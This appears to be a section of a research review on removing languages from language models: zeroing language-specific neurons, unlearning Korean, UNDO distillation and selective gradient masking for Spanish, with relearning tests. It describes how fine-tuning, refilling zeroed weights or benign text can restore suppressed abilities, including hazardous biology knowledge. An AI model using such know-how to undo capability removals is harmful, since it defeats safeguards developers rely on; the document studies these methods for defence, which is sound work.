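∂L/∂g = (δ·v)(x·u) s′(x·g) x

The gradient for each group contains a factor from each of the other two. If a provider zeroes only v, the neuron contributes nothing, but it still computes its activation a, so v receives a gradient and moves away from zero at the first training step. From the next step, g and u can change as well. The same happens if only g or only u is zero.

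If any two of the neuron's three sets of weights are zero, all three gradients are zero, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves the neuron inactive however long it runs. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights a little at each step, doesn't reactivate it either, because a weight of zero stays at zero. Older models such as GPT-2 also give each neuron a constant term, which the provider would have to set to zero as well.

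All of these deletions give exactly the same outputs when the provider releases the model, but they differ in which weights they leave intact. Zeroing only v is the weakest choice because the neuron still responds to the language as before, so training only has to find a useful output direction for it. This may be easy, since Gurgurov and colleagues found that when they trained language-specific neurons on a new language, the output weights in later layers changed three to five times as much as the input weights.

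Zeroing all three groups is therefore better, and takes the provider no extra work. But it erases only the information stored in those neurons. Anyone who inspects the file can find the rows of zeros and fill them with small random numbers, which makes the neurons trainable again. They may not need to, because the other neurons still receive gradients. Deleting even the long Tibetan list from Llama 3.1 8B would leave 99.7 per cent of the model's neurons in place.

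### Recovery through the undamaged parts

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, tested whether the rest of a model can take over when the damaged parts can't recover. They tried to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of a single larger one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

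The researchers damaged each expert in turn and measured the effect on two English tests. They then took roughly a hundred of the experts that mattered most for grammar and overwrote their weights with random numbers. In a second copy of the model, they did the same to the experts that mattered most for meaning. They froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday English conversations.

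| Test | Intact | Damaged | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% |
| Judging similarity in meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 |

Retraining recovered about 44 per cent of the loss in grammar and 25 per cent of the loss in meaning. Since the damaged experts were frozen, the improvement had to come from other parts of the model. Recovery may be greater after zeroing, because zeroed neurons add nothing to the model's output, while experts with random weights keep adding noise.

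Both scores rose above their original levels, to 98.9 per cent and 0.619, after the model was trained on the same kind of material as the tests. That isn't a fair measure of recovery, because the intact model never had this training. But someone trying to restore a language would do something similar, by training the model directly on text in that language.

Deleting experts altogether gives a similar result. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) shrank OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B into a translation model by removing the 69 per cent of its experts that translation used least. The average translation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.942 to 0.859, then rose to 0.904 after brief training on 10,000 translations by the original model. With 87.5 per cent of the experts removed, the score after the same training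 was still 0.871.

A provider that wanted to block a language would remove the experts that language used most, so its model would have further to recover. Martin and colleagues also had to train all the remaining weights, because training only a small addition to the model, which takes less compute, did not make up for whole missing blocks. This suggests that large deletions can increase the compute needed for recovery, but a list of language-specific neurons is far smaller than two thirds of a model's experts.

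### Harmless text can bring back unlearned facts

In the experiments so far, researchers retrained the model on purpose, but a model can also regain unlearned material when someone fine-tunes it on harmless text for another reason. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using facts about invented authors and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They trained the model to unlearn ten authors, without deleting any neurons, and then tried to restore the authors' full names by fine-tuning it on two kinds of text.

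One kind of retraining text gave other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other kind asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the unlearned questions. The similarly worded questions were consistently better at restoring the names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, they brought names back within a few updates, while text about the same authors restored nothing even with long training.

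Every answer began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase more than the name that followed. The forgotten names therefore returned when training on other authors restored the phrase. When the researchers used GPT-4o to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned in models that had gone through 50 unlearning steps.

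Wording is probably not the only factor, because in a separate test on Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

For a language, the equivalent of harmless text with a similar form is unclear, but it may be text in a related language. A company that fine-tunes a model on Portuguese customer service messages, for instance, might unintentionally restore some of its Spanish. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the gradient argument gives one way it could happen. If the provider had zeroed only the output weights of the Spanish neurons, Portuguese text would still activate the neurons that the two languages share, and training would start to restore them.

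The low-compute methods that failed to repair GPT-OSS worked very well here. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, restored the names faster than training the whole model. This is probably because unlearning had left most of the information in place, so a small correction was enough. LoRA might also restore a suppressed language if deactivating language-specific neurons leaves most of the language intact, as the weak results in chat models suggest.

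### Training language-specific neurons

The remaining evidence comes from attempts to improve a model's ability in a language by training the neurons associated with that language. Zhao and colleagues did this with an intact Mistral 7B, using 400 Wikipedia documents per language and changing only about 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

| Language tested | No training | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
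|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Training an equal number of random neurons did nothing, so the choice of neurons mattered. But English improved more than any of the four languages the researchers trained, even though they used no English text. The trained neurons may therefore have a more general function than their name implies. The gains also stopped early, and in a test on larger languages, training on 800 documents gave worse results than training on 400.

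Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that training language-specific neurons did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's performance in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu. They trained the neurons on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the model's score without this training. Training random neurons gave similar results.

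The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mondal and colleagues used only English examples of the task, so the neurons were not trained on any Hindi or Urdu text. Their result is evidence against being able to improve a model's performance in a language without training on text in that language. Someone trying to restore a deleted language would train on such text.

Gurgurov and colleagues did that on a larger scale, with up to 100 million tokens for each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They used LAPE to select neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and compared training those neurons with several alternatives.

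| What they trained | Average score in the 12 languages | Translation from English into them | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 11.6 | 63.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 33.0 | 16.6 | 63.0 |
| The same number of random neurons | 29.9 | 15.8 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 28.4 | 15.6 | 56.1 |
| Whole model | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.5 |

Training the language-specific neurons gave the best overall result, but training random neurons still produced about 85 per cent of the gain in translation into the new languages. A model can therefore improve in a language without training the neurons specific to it. Even if those neurons stayed deactivated, the model could probably relearn to write the language by training others.

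Retraining may reduce the model's general ability. Training random neurons lowered it by about four points, and training the whole model did much worse damage, so a careless attempt to restore a language could spoil the model. A user who only wants readable Korean might accept some loss, and could reduce it by training fewer weights or mixing in other text.

A model with its language neurons deactivated would also probably keep part of the language. When Mondal and colleagues set the neurons identified by LAPE to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at judging pairs of sentences fell by at most 1.5 points. The share of exactly correct answers in a reading test fell much further, from 56 to 33 per cent in Chinese and from 38 to 23 per cent in Hindi. So there was real damage to repair, but the model could still answer many of the questions.

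These results suggest that fine-tuning on a few hundred documents might restore some of a deactivated language, and that much more text would restore most of it. The first estimate is less certain because the study that used so few documents started with an intact model. Neither estimate shows whether the language would return faster than a model could learn it from scratch, which the experiments on Korean measured.

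## Removing Korean from a small model: suppression compared with a fresh start

Lee and colleagues compared how fast a model regains suppressed Korean with how fast a model of the same design learns Korean for the first time. They suppressed Korean by training rather than by deactivating neurons, and they used a model small enough that they could also train a version that had never seen Korean. Every suppressed model that kept its original weights regained Korean quickly, while new models trained from scratch to imitate the suppressed ones learned it much more slowly.

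### Two models that differ in their Korean

Each model has about 100 million parameters and follows the design of Google's Gemma 2, with 14 layers and 1,280 neurons per layer. About 80 million of the parameters are outside those layers, because the models use Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and store a vector of 320 numbers for each token.

The bilingual model, called the reference model, was trained on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. The oracle was trained on a billion tokens of English only, so it shows what perfect removal of Korean would look like.

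The researchers measured skill in each language by the model's loss on half a million tokens of unfamiliar text. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. The reference model had a loss of 4.94 in English and 3.47 in Korean, or perplexities of about 139 and 32. The lower Korean loss doesn't mean the model was better at Korean, because the vocabulary probably splits Korean into smaller pieces that are easier to predict. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45 in any language.

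A perplexity of 139 is far too high for fluent writing, so the experiments show how well a model predicts Korean text but not whether the Korean it writes is usable.

### Matching a model that never saw Korean

Many unlearning methods aim to make a model's outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues tested how much protection this gives when it works almost perfectly. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The oracle was the teacher, and the reference model was the student. At each position in a mixture of English and Korean text, training reduced the difference between their predictions:

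difference = Σ p_oracle(t) ln(p_oracle(t) / p_student(t))

Here p(t) is the probability a model gives to token t. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. The sum fell almost to zero, so the reference model now predicted Korean about as badly as the oracle, which had never seen any. The researchers trained a second student the same way from random weights, and it matched the oracle just as closely.

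They then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. This used about eight million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean in the reference model's original training. They repeated this with ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and used the best result at each point.

The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did, while the student that began with random weights relearned it about as fast as the oracle. This held at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues present the results as curves and do not estimate how much less text the first student needed, which is the number a provider would most want.

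Comparison with the second student, which started from random weights, rules out two simpler explanations for why the first relearned Korean faster. The match with the oracle was imperfect, so the first student's predictions might still have contained traces of Korean. Both students also processed Korean text during distillation, which might have taught them something about the language. Both explanations apply equally to the second student, yet it relearned slowly, so the difference must come from the first student's starting weights.

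A 300-million-parameter model showed the same pattern with arithmetic. The researchers trained it to match an oracle that had learned only addition and subtraction, and it still regained multiplication and division faster than the oracle learned them.

A provider therefore can't show that a language is gone by testing what the model writes. Even a tester who could see the probability of every possible next token would have found almost no difference between the first student and the oracle on ordinary text. Similarly, even if deactivating neurons stopped a model from producing any Korean, that alone would not show that the model had lost the language.

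### Why the language comes back

The study's lead author, Bruce Lee, offers an explanation in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours, so abilities are not stored separately. Most unlearning methods change those weights very little, so later training can most easily improve the model's Korean by reconnecting Korean text to the structure that is still there. Lee notes that the evidence consistently supports this account, but that there is no formal argument that it must be true.

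*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which unlearning can produce neurons that stop the model from showing some knowledge it still has. Further training might then only have to weaken these neurons for the model to show that knowledge again. Deactivation doesn't create such neurons, but it leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Three ways to unlearn Korean

In practice, a provider that is unlearning a language has no oracle to imitate, because if it had one, it could release that instead. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried three standard unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU from the 174-language tests. Each method minimises the sum of two terms, one that suppresses Korean and one that protects English.

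For gradient difference (GradDiff), the sum is the loss on English minus the loss on Korean:

−L_Korean + L_English

Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) replaces the first term with a measure of how far the model's predictions on Korean text are from giving every token the same probability:

D_uniform + L_English

Leaving out the constants that balance the two terms, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

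‖h_Korean − r‖² + ‖h_English − h_original‖²

Here h is the model's internal vector at certain layers and r is a fixed random vector. RMU pushes h towards r on Korean text and keeps h close to its value in the original model on English text.

None of the methods needed much text. GradDiff and MaxEnt each used about 400 Korean passages, running for 100 steps with four passages at a time. RMU ran for 500 steps. The researchers tried eight learning rates for each method, and the table shows the range of results.

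| Method | Korean loss (3.47 before) | English loss (4.94 before) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 30.6 to 35.1 | 4.99 to 5.08 |
| MaxEnt | 11.3 to 12.4 | 4.94 to 4.99 |
| RMU | 7.3 to 11.3 | 5.46 to 9.85 |

MaxEnt gave the cleanest result. At its strongest setting, Korean loss rose to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from random guessing, while English loss rose by only 0.05.

GradDiff raised the model's loss on Korean to 35, far higher than random guessing would give. At that loss, the model typically gave the correct Korean token a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion. A model that did not know Korean would not assign such low probabilities, so anyone who measured the loss could tell that someone had tampered with the model's Korean.

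RMU did badly at both suppressing Korean and preserving English. Its weakest setting suppressed Korean the least and still raised English perplexity by about 70 per cent. With RMU at its strongest setting, the model was nearly as bad at English as at Korean. This may be because the researchers applied RMU to layers 5 to 11 of 14, and languages tend to share the middle layers.

Judged by loss alone, MaxEnt separated two languages far more cleanly than any of the neuron deactivations in Llama did. But all three unlearned models rapidly regained Korean when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on it.

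### Starting again from random weights

The researchers then used each unlearned model as the teacher for a new student that had the same design but started from random weights. The student trained on the original mixture of English and Korean text for as many steps as the original model had. It learned to copy the teacher's probabilities for the next token rather than to predict the actual token.

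On English text, these probabilities contain most of what the teacher has learned. On Korean text, a MaxEnt teacher gives nearly every token the same probability, so the student mostly learns to make equally uninformative predictions. The teacher's weights still contain information about which Korean tokens tend to follow which, but the student never receives those weights.

All the students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained only on English. This was true for both the average learning rate and the one that restored Korean fastest.

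The result depends on how well the teacher has suppressed the ability. In the arithmetic experiments, the RMU teacher still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3 per cent for MaxEnt. It also did worse on addition and subtraction, scoring 62 per cent to MaxEnt's 80. Its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher did, but less well than the other students.

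This is a problem for a provider that hopes to make neuron deactivation permanent through distillation. For example, Le and Li's chat model still answered fairly well in Vietnamese after they zeroed its Vietnamese neurons, so a student model trained to copy it would probably learn a good deal of the language. A method such as MaxEnt would be a better first step, and it doesn't require a list of language-specific neurons.

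In the later essay, Lee also connects the slow relearning with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. Lee says this happens only when both models start from the same weights, which would make a student with random weights safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models that share neither their starting weights nor their training data, size or architecture. A student with random weights could therefore still pick up hidden traits. But the traits in that research are preferences, such as liking a particular animal, and the evidence that students relearn Korean slowly doesn't depend on Lee's explanation.

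The main drawback of distillation is that it requires another full training run. In the same number of steps, a provider could train a new model on text with the Korean removed. Lee and colleagues argue that such filtering is often impractical because someone has to label all the training data, whereas their unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of it.

The argument is strong for something like dangerous biology, which is hard to separate from ordinary science. It is weaker for Korean, because automatic language detectors can sort most web pages with little computation, even if they miss stray Korean in English ones. Distillation makes most sense for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and could unlearn the language in the large model first. The Korean experiments did not test that case directly, because they used students the same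 size as their teachers.

### Damaging the model instead of replacing it

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method that keeps part of the suppressed model. They call it UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts with a suppressed model, in this case from MaxEnt, and damages a copy by shrinking every weight and adding random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

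Here θ is the model's weights, and N is a set of random values like those a new model starts with. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the random values. When both are 1, the result is a completely new model.

In most of the Korean experiments, β was 0.1, so the damage came mainly from shrinking the weights. For example, with α at 0.6, a weight of 0.50 with a random value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Changing β affected the results much less than changing α did.

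The damaged copy then becomes the student, with the suppressed model as its teacher. Distillation continues until the student has recovered at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance in English or has gone through the original training text once, and it takes longer when the copy is more damaged.

The researchers measured how well the repaired model resisted relearning with

robustness = (L_UNDO − L_unlearned) / (L_filtered − L_unlearned)

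where each L is the Korean loss after relearning. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to the original unlearning. A value of 1 means that it worked as well as training on filtered text. They tested values of α up to 0.8, with five random seeds.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the number of training steps, and even an α of 0.2 improved it noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefits became meaningful only at an α of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. If the relationship for Korean is roughly linear, half of that robustness would take about 30 to 40 per cent of the compute needed for retraining.

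These percentages probably understate the compute UNDO needs, because they compare numbers of training steps. A training step takes about as much compute as running the model forwards three times. Distillation also runs the teacher once, which adds about a third to each step when the two models are the same size. On that estimate, UNDO would use between 80 and 107 per cent of the compute needed for retraining, unless the developer had stored the teacher's predictions beforehand. UNDO would still need far fewer labels, but it would save little or no compute.

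UNDO resisted relearning better than the alternatives that need less compute. Lee and colleagues compared it with several other methods, including two designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the output, and representation noising adds noise to the model's internal vectors for the unwanted material. Both deteriorated significantly under the stronger attacks, while UNDO stayed close to the filtered model after 40 steps of relearning (at most about 650,000 tokens of Korean) and after 500.

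*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a large random change to a model's weights can make the model appear robust while ruining it. It reports that a better predictor of robustness is whether the changes concentrate on weights that matter for the unwanted material and spare the rest.

UNDO damages every weight by the same proportion, so it might need less compute if the damage fell mainly on the parts that handle Korean. Lists of language-specific neurons could guide where to add noise. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would probably fail if the lists leave out as much of a language as they seem to leave out of English in Llama 3.1.

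### Repairing a larger model

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a released model with two billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity rather than a language. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about five points. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and lost ability.

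Distillation did not restore the model's original MMLU score of 0.55. After distillation, the score was 0.49 with α at 0.25 and 0.37 with α at 0.35. With α at 0.6, the value that had worked well for Korean, it was 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the two trillion in its original training. In the Korean experiments, an α of 0.6 had required about 35 per cent of the original text. The same share for Gemma 2 2B would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford that, but the method's success at this scale is still a prediction.

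Research on medical knowledge suggests that the difference between suppressing an ability and never training it may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the unlearning method RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as teaching medical knowledge to a model trained without the medical tokens. RMU also lost its resistance to retraining faster than filtering did as models grew.

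It is also possible to go further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of several small models. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match a model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Model with about one billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
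|---|---|
| Filtered training text | 100,000 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtered, with suppression throughout training | 2,090,000 |

RMU after training added little at any size. The advantage of suppression during training grew from three times the filtered model's figure at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. The absolute numbers don't carry over to languages, because a model trained without medical text has still learned the English in which medical papers are written, whereas a model trained without Korean has to learn the vocabulary and grammar as well. The comparison still suggests that a developer who plans ahead can do better than one who tries to remove a language afterwards.

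### What would change in a commercial model

Korean made up half of the reference model's training text, a far larger share than any language except English has in Llama 2. A model with less Korean would have less to remove, but it would also know many other languages. Even if it had never seen Korean, it could draw on Japanese or Chinese, so it might learn Korean faster than the English-only oracle did. Removal could then have a smaller advantage over suppression than it had in the experiment.

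With only two languages, the experiment also could not measure damage to related ones. MaxEnt barely affected English while suppressing Korean, but the two languages have different scripts and share little vocabulary. Suppressing Spanish without damaging Portuguese would be a harder test.

Even complete removal would not keep Korean out of an open-weight model permanently, because anyone could teach it the language from scratch. Salim and colleagues' work on Javanese and Sundanese showed that teaching a model a language can be affordable, and plenty of Korean text is available for training.

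The Korean results suggest that a model would also quickly relearn a language suppressed by deactivating neurons. Unlearning by training made the model's predictions on Korean text almost exactly match those of the oracle, a model that had never seen Korean. That is a more thorough change than switching off a fraction of a per cent of the neurons, yet the model still relearned Korean quickly. However, zeroing a neuron's weights erases the information stored in them, while unlearning by training may leave much of it in place, so the two methods could behave differently.

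Researchers could settle this with the same set-up by zeroing the Korean neurons in the bilingual model, fine-tuning it on Korean for 500 steps, and comparing its loss with the oracle's. The experiment would need little computing power, since training the original models took two to three days on a few graphics processors and each relearning run needed only one processor.

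## Confining Spanish to a few neurons during training, then deleting them

Korean came back quickly in Lee and colleagues' experiments because unlearning had barely changed most of the weights. A developer can instead decide, before training starts, which neurons will learn a language. Shilov and colleagues did this with Spanish, using a method they call selective gradient masking. After training, they zeroed the reserved neurons, about 3 per cent of the total, and their small model then predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model trained without any Spanish.

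### Where each kind of text can be learned

The model has 64 million parameters and 12 layers. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for Spanish. They then applied a different rule to each of three kinds of training text.

| Text | When the model predicts | When it learns from its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | The whole model is on | Only the reserved parts change |
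| Labelled English, a quarter of the English text | The reserved parts are off | Only the other parts change |
| Unlabelled text, meaning the remaining English and any Spanish without a label | The whole model is on | Every part can change |

On labelled Spanish, the program sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved parts. In simplified form, with θ for weights, L for the model's error and η for the learning rate, the update is

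θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η ∂L/∂θ_reserved

θ_other ← θ_other

Training on Spanish text can therefore use what the rest of the model has learned from English, but can't change it. Under the rule for labelled English, the model trains without the reserved parts, which prepares it for their deletion.

The table of token vectors is an exception. It was trained on both languages, because many Spanish tokens hardly occur in English. The table holds 512 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 25.7 million parameters. That is 40 per cent of the model, and the deletion leaves it unchanged.

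The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which blocked gradients at the activations of chosen layers. A neuron with activation aᵢ and output direction vᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the model's running sum, so the gradient for vᵢ is aᵢ times the gradient for the sum. Blocking the gradient at aᵢ therefore protects the neuron's input weights but still lets vᵢ change. It also disturbs the gradients of everything earlier in the model. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by letting the gradients flow normally and discarding the unwanted weight updates in every layer.

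### English and Spanish children's stories

The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, and a Spanish translation of it by the model Claude 3 Haiku. The Spanish version has more tokens than the English one (718 million against 466 million) because the tokeniser was built mainly for English and splits Spanish into smaller pieces. English and Spanish share an alphabet and many words, which makes them harder to separate than English and Korean.

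The researchers mainly compared selective gradient masking with data filtering, which leaves out all text labelled as Spanish. To imitate a detector that misses some Spanish, they removed the labels from some of the Spanish text. The filtered model then trained on that text as if it were English, while selective gradient masking treated it as unlabelled.

Deleting neurons can make the probabilities of Spanish tokens extremely low, as GradDiff did with Korean, and so exaggerate how much Spanish the model has lost. The researchers therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring. This would fix a model's poor Spanish results if the only cause was that it gave Spanish tokens too little probability overall.

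Shilov and colleagues present the losses as curves, without exact figures. When 1 per cent of the Spanish (about seven million tokens) was unlabelled, selective gradient masking gave almost the same Spanish loss as perfect filtering. Ordinary filtering with the same 1 per cent unlabelled left the model noticeably better at Spanish. Selective gradient masking also did better than the earlier form of gradient routing in both languages, at every share of unlabelled Spanish they tried.

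The method made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final loss on English text was about what the imperfectly filtered model had reached 80 per cent of the way through training. Filtering also took less compute, since it skipped nearly all the Spanish stories.

If the detector finds every Spanish story, filtering removes Spanish as well as selective gradient masking does and is the better choice. Masking had the greatest advantage when the detector found between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish. Language detectors usually find far more than that, so masking is less useful for languages than for subjects that are hard to label. However, the filtered model still learned a good deal of Spanish from just 1 per cent of the Spanish stories.

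The researchers don't report what the model writes after a Spanish opening, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would continue in broken Spanish or switch to English.

### How much unlabelled Spanish leaks

Unlabelled Spanish is free to change any weight, so some of it should end up outside the reserved parts and survive the deletion. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss as the model with the deletion. They define

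leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from any Spanish the filter missed.

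Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had eight million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would work better in large models, but 8 to 64 million parameters is a narrow range from which to predict results at many billions.

The 0.7 per cent may also be too low. The researchers measured leakage without correcting for extremely low probabilities, to make the model sizes easier to compare. If this left the loss exaggerated, the model would appear to have learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it had.

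Another weakness is that the unlabelled Spanish was a random sample, whereas real detectors tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as short or mixed-language messages. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a post on their own later work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) list non-random label errors among the open questions.

### Why unlabelled Spanish goes to the reserved neurons

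Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption. Training on labelled Spanish first builds features in the reserved neurons that help predict Spanish. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled Spanish, so the model already predicts it fairly well, leaving less error for the other weights to learn from.

In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers found signs that restricting where a model learns one word can also affect where it learns related words. When the next word was "California", they let the training signal pass through only one number in the model's internal vector in some layers. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", although they had not restricted the signal for those words. By analogy, a developer might need to label only part of a language for the model to learn the rest in the same neurons.

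Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They switched off all the masking in a model trained with perfect labels and measured how much each new story would change each group of weights, relative to the group's size. Spanish stories would mostly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mostly change the others.

Spanish text changed the other weights almost as much as English text did, which seems hard to reconcile with a leakage of less than 1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but they did not test this.

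### A relearning test on biology

Low leakage shows only that the model predicts Spanish badly after the deletion. The Korean experiments showed that this does not prove the language has been removed. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn Spanish. They tested relearning only on biology, with a larger model of 254 million parameters.

They trained that model on English Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology articles. After deleting the reserved parts, they fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The table shows how long each model took to match a model trained on everything at predicting biology text.

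| How the model lost biology | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this test, selective gradient masking removed biology about as thoroughly as never training on it. The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the subject took about two thirds of that amount after selective gradient masking and about a tenth after RMU, the only unlearning method in the comparison. RMU had also been the weakest of the three on Korean.

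The difference between 325 and 350 steps means little, because all the figures are multiples of 25 and the gap may be only one interval between measurements.

Selective gradient masking also left the model slightly worse at general knowledge, which might make it slower to relearn any subject. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with copies of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general knowledge was equally poor. The masked model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the copy filtered only for biology. But its biology improved faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that it had lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

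The biology result may not carry over to Spanish, because text labelled as Spanish changed the token vectors, which stayed in the model after the deletion, whereas text labelled as biology could not change them. These vectors probably record which Spanish words are used alike, which would make Spanish easier to restore than to teach to a filtered model. How much easier is unknown, but testing this would take little compute or new code, since the models are small and the code is public.

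### Neurons chosen before and after training

Ordinary training does not confine a language to the neurons that researchers later associate with it. Every Spanish sentence could also change neurons that LAPE does not list, and zeroing the listed neurons leaves those changes in place. With selective gradient masking, labelled Spanish changes only neurons chosen in advance, so deleting them removes all the changes it made.

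The number of neurons deleted matters much less. In Lo and colleagues' experiment, DistilBERT recovered quickly from losing half its neurons. Shilov and colleagues deleted under 2 per cent of the neurons in their biology model, and relearning took as long as in a model that had never been trained on biology. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast is large. Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned concepts return so quickly because it is very hard to find exactly which part of a network is responsible for a task after training.

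But routing does not guarantee thorough removal. Cloud and colleagues used their own version on a 28-million-parameter model to remove stories that mentioned trees or forests, then retrained the model on 64 such stories. After allowing for general damage to the model, routing resisted retraining no better than RMU, and filtering resisted it best. The later method's stricter blocking probably explains much of the improvement, although the two tests also differ in model size and subject.

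### Two models from one training run

Because the neurons are deleted only after training, a single training run produces two versions of the model, one with the ability and one without. Shilov and colleagues intend the first for trusted users, such as medical researchers who need its knowledge of biology. If the ability were Spanish, a company could keep the version that knows Spanish on its own servers and release the other for download.

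The two versions call for opposing design choices. If only a few neurons can learn a subject, the model doesn't learn it well. The researchers measured this shortfall in biology by how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to do equally well.

| Set-up | Biology before deletion | Biology after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 64 reserved neurons per layer, strict masking | Equal to 85% less compute | Equal to 99% less compute |
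| 256 reserved neurons per layer, looser masking | Equal to 30% less compute | Equal to 88% less compute |

With strict masking, the "full" version was of little use. The looser set-up let biology text change the token vectors and the neurons' output directions throughout the model. This made the full version much better at biology, but more biology knowledge remained after the deletion. Filtering out the biology articles gave a figure of 95 per cent.

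Deletion also made the model worse at related subjects. With strict masking, it did only as well in medicine, chemistry and earth science as an ordinary model trained with 38 per cent less compute. On general knowledge, the loss was equivalent to about 5 per cent less compute. Deleting Spanish might also weaken related languages but, as with Korean, this can't be tested in a model with only two languages.

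Roland and colleagues developed the two-version idea into a method called GRAM. They add a small block of neurons to each layer for every restricted subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's block but only sometimes updates the shared weights. With four subjects, the operator can choose among 16 combinations of blocks to keep or delete after one training run. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so the method is untested on human languages.

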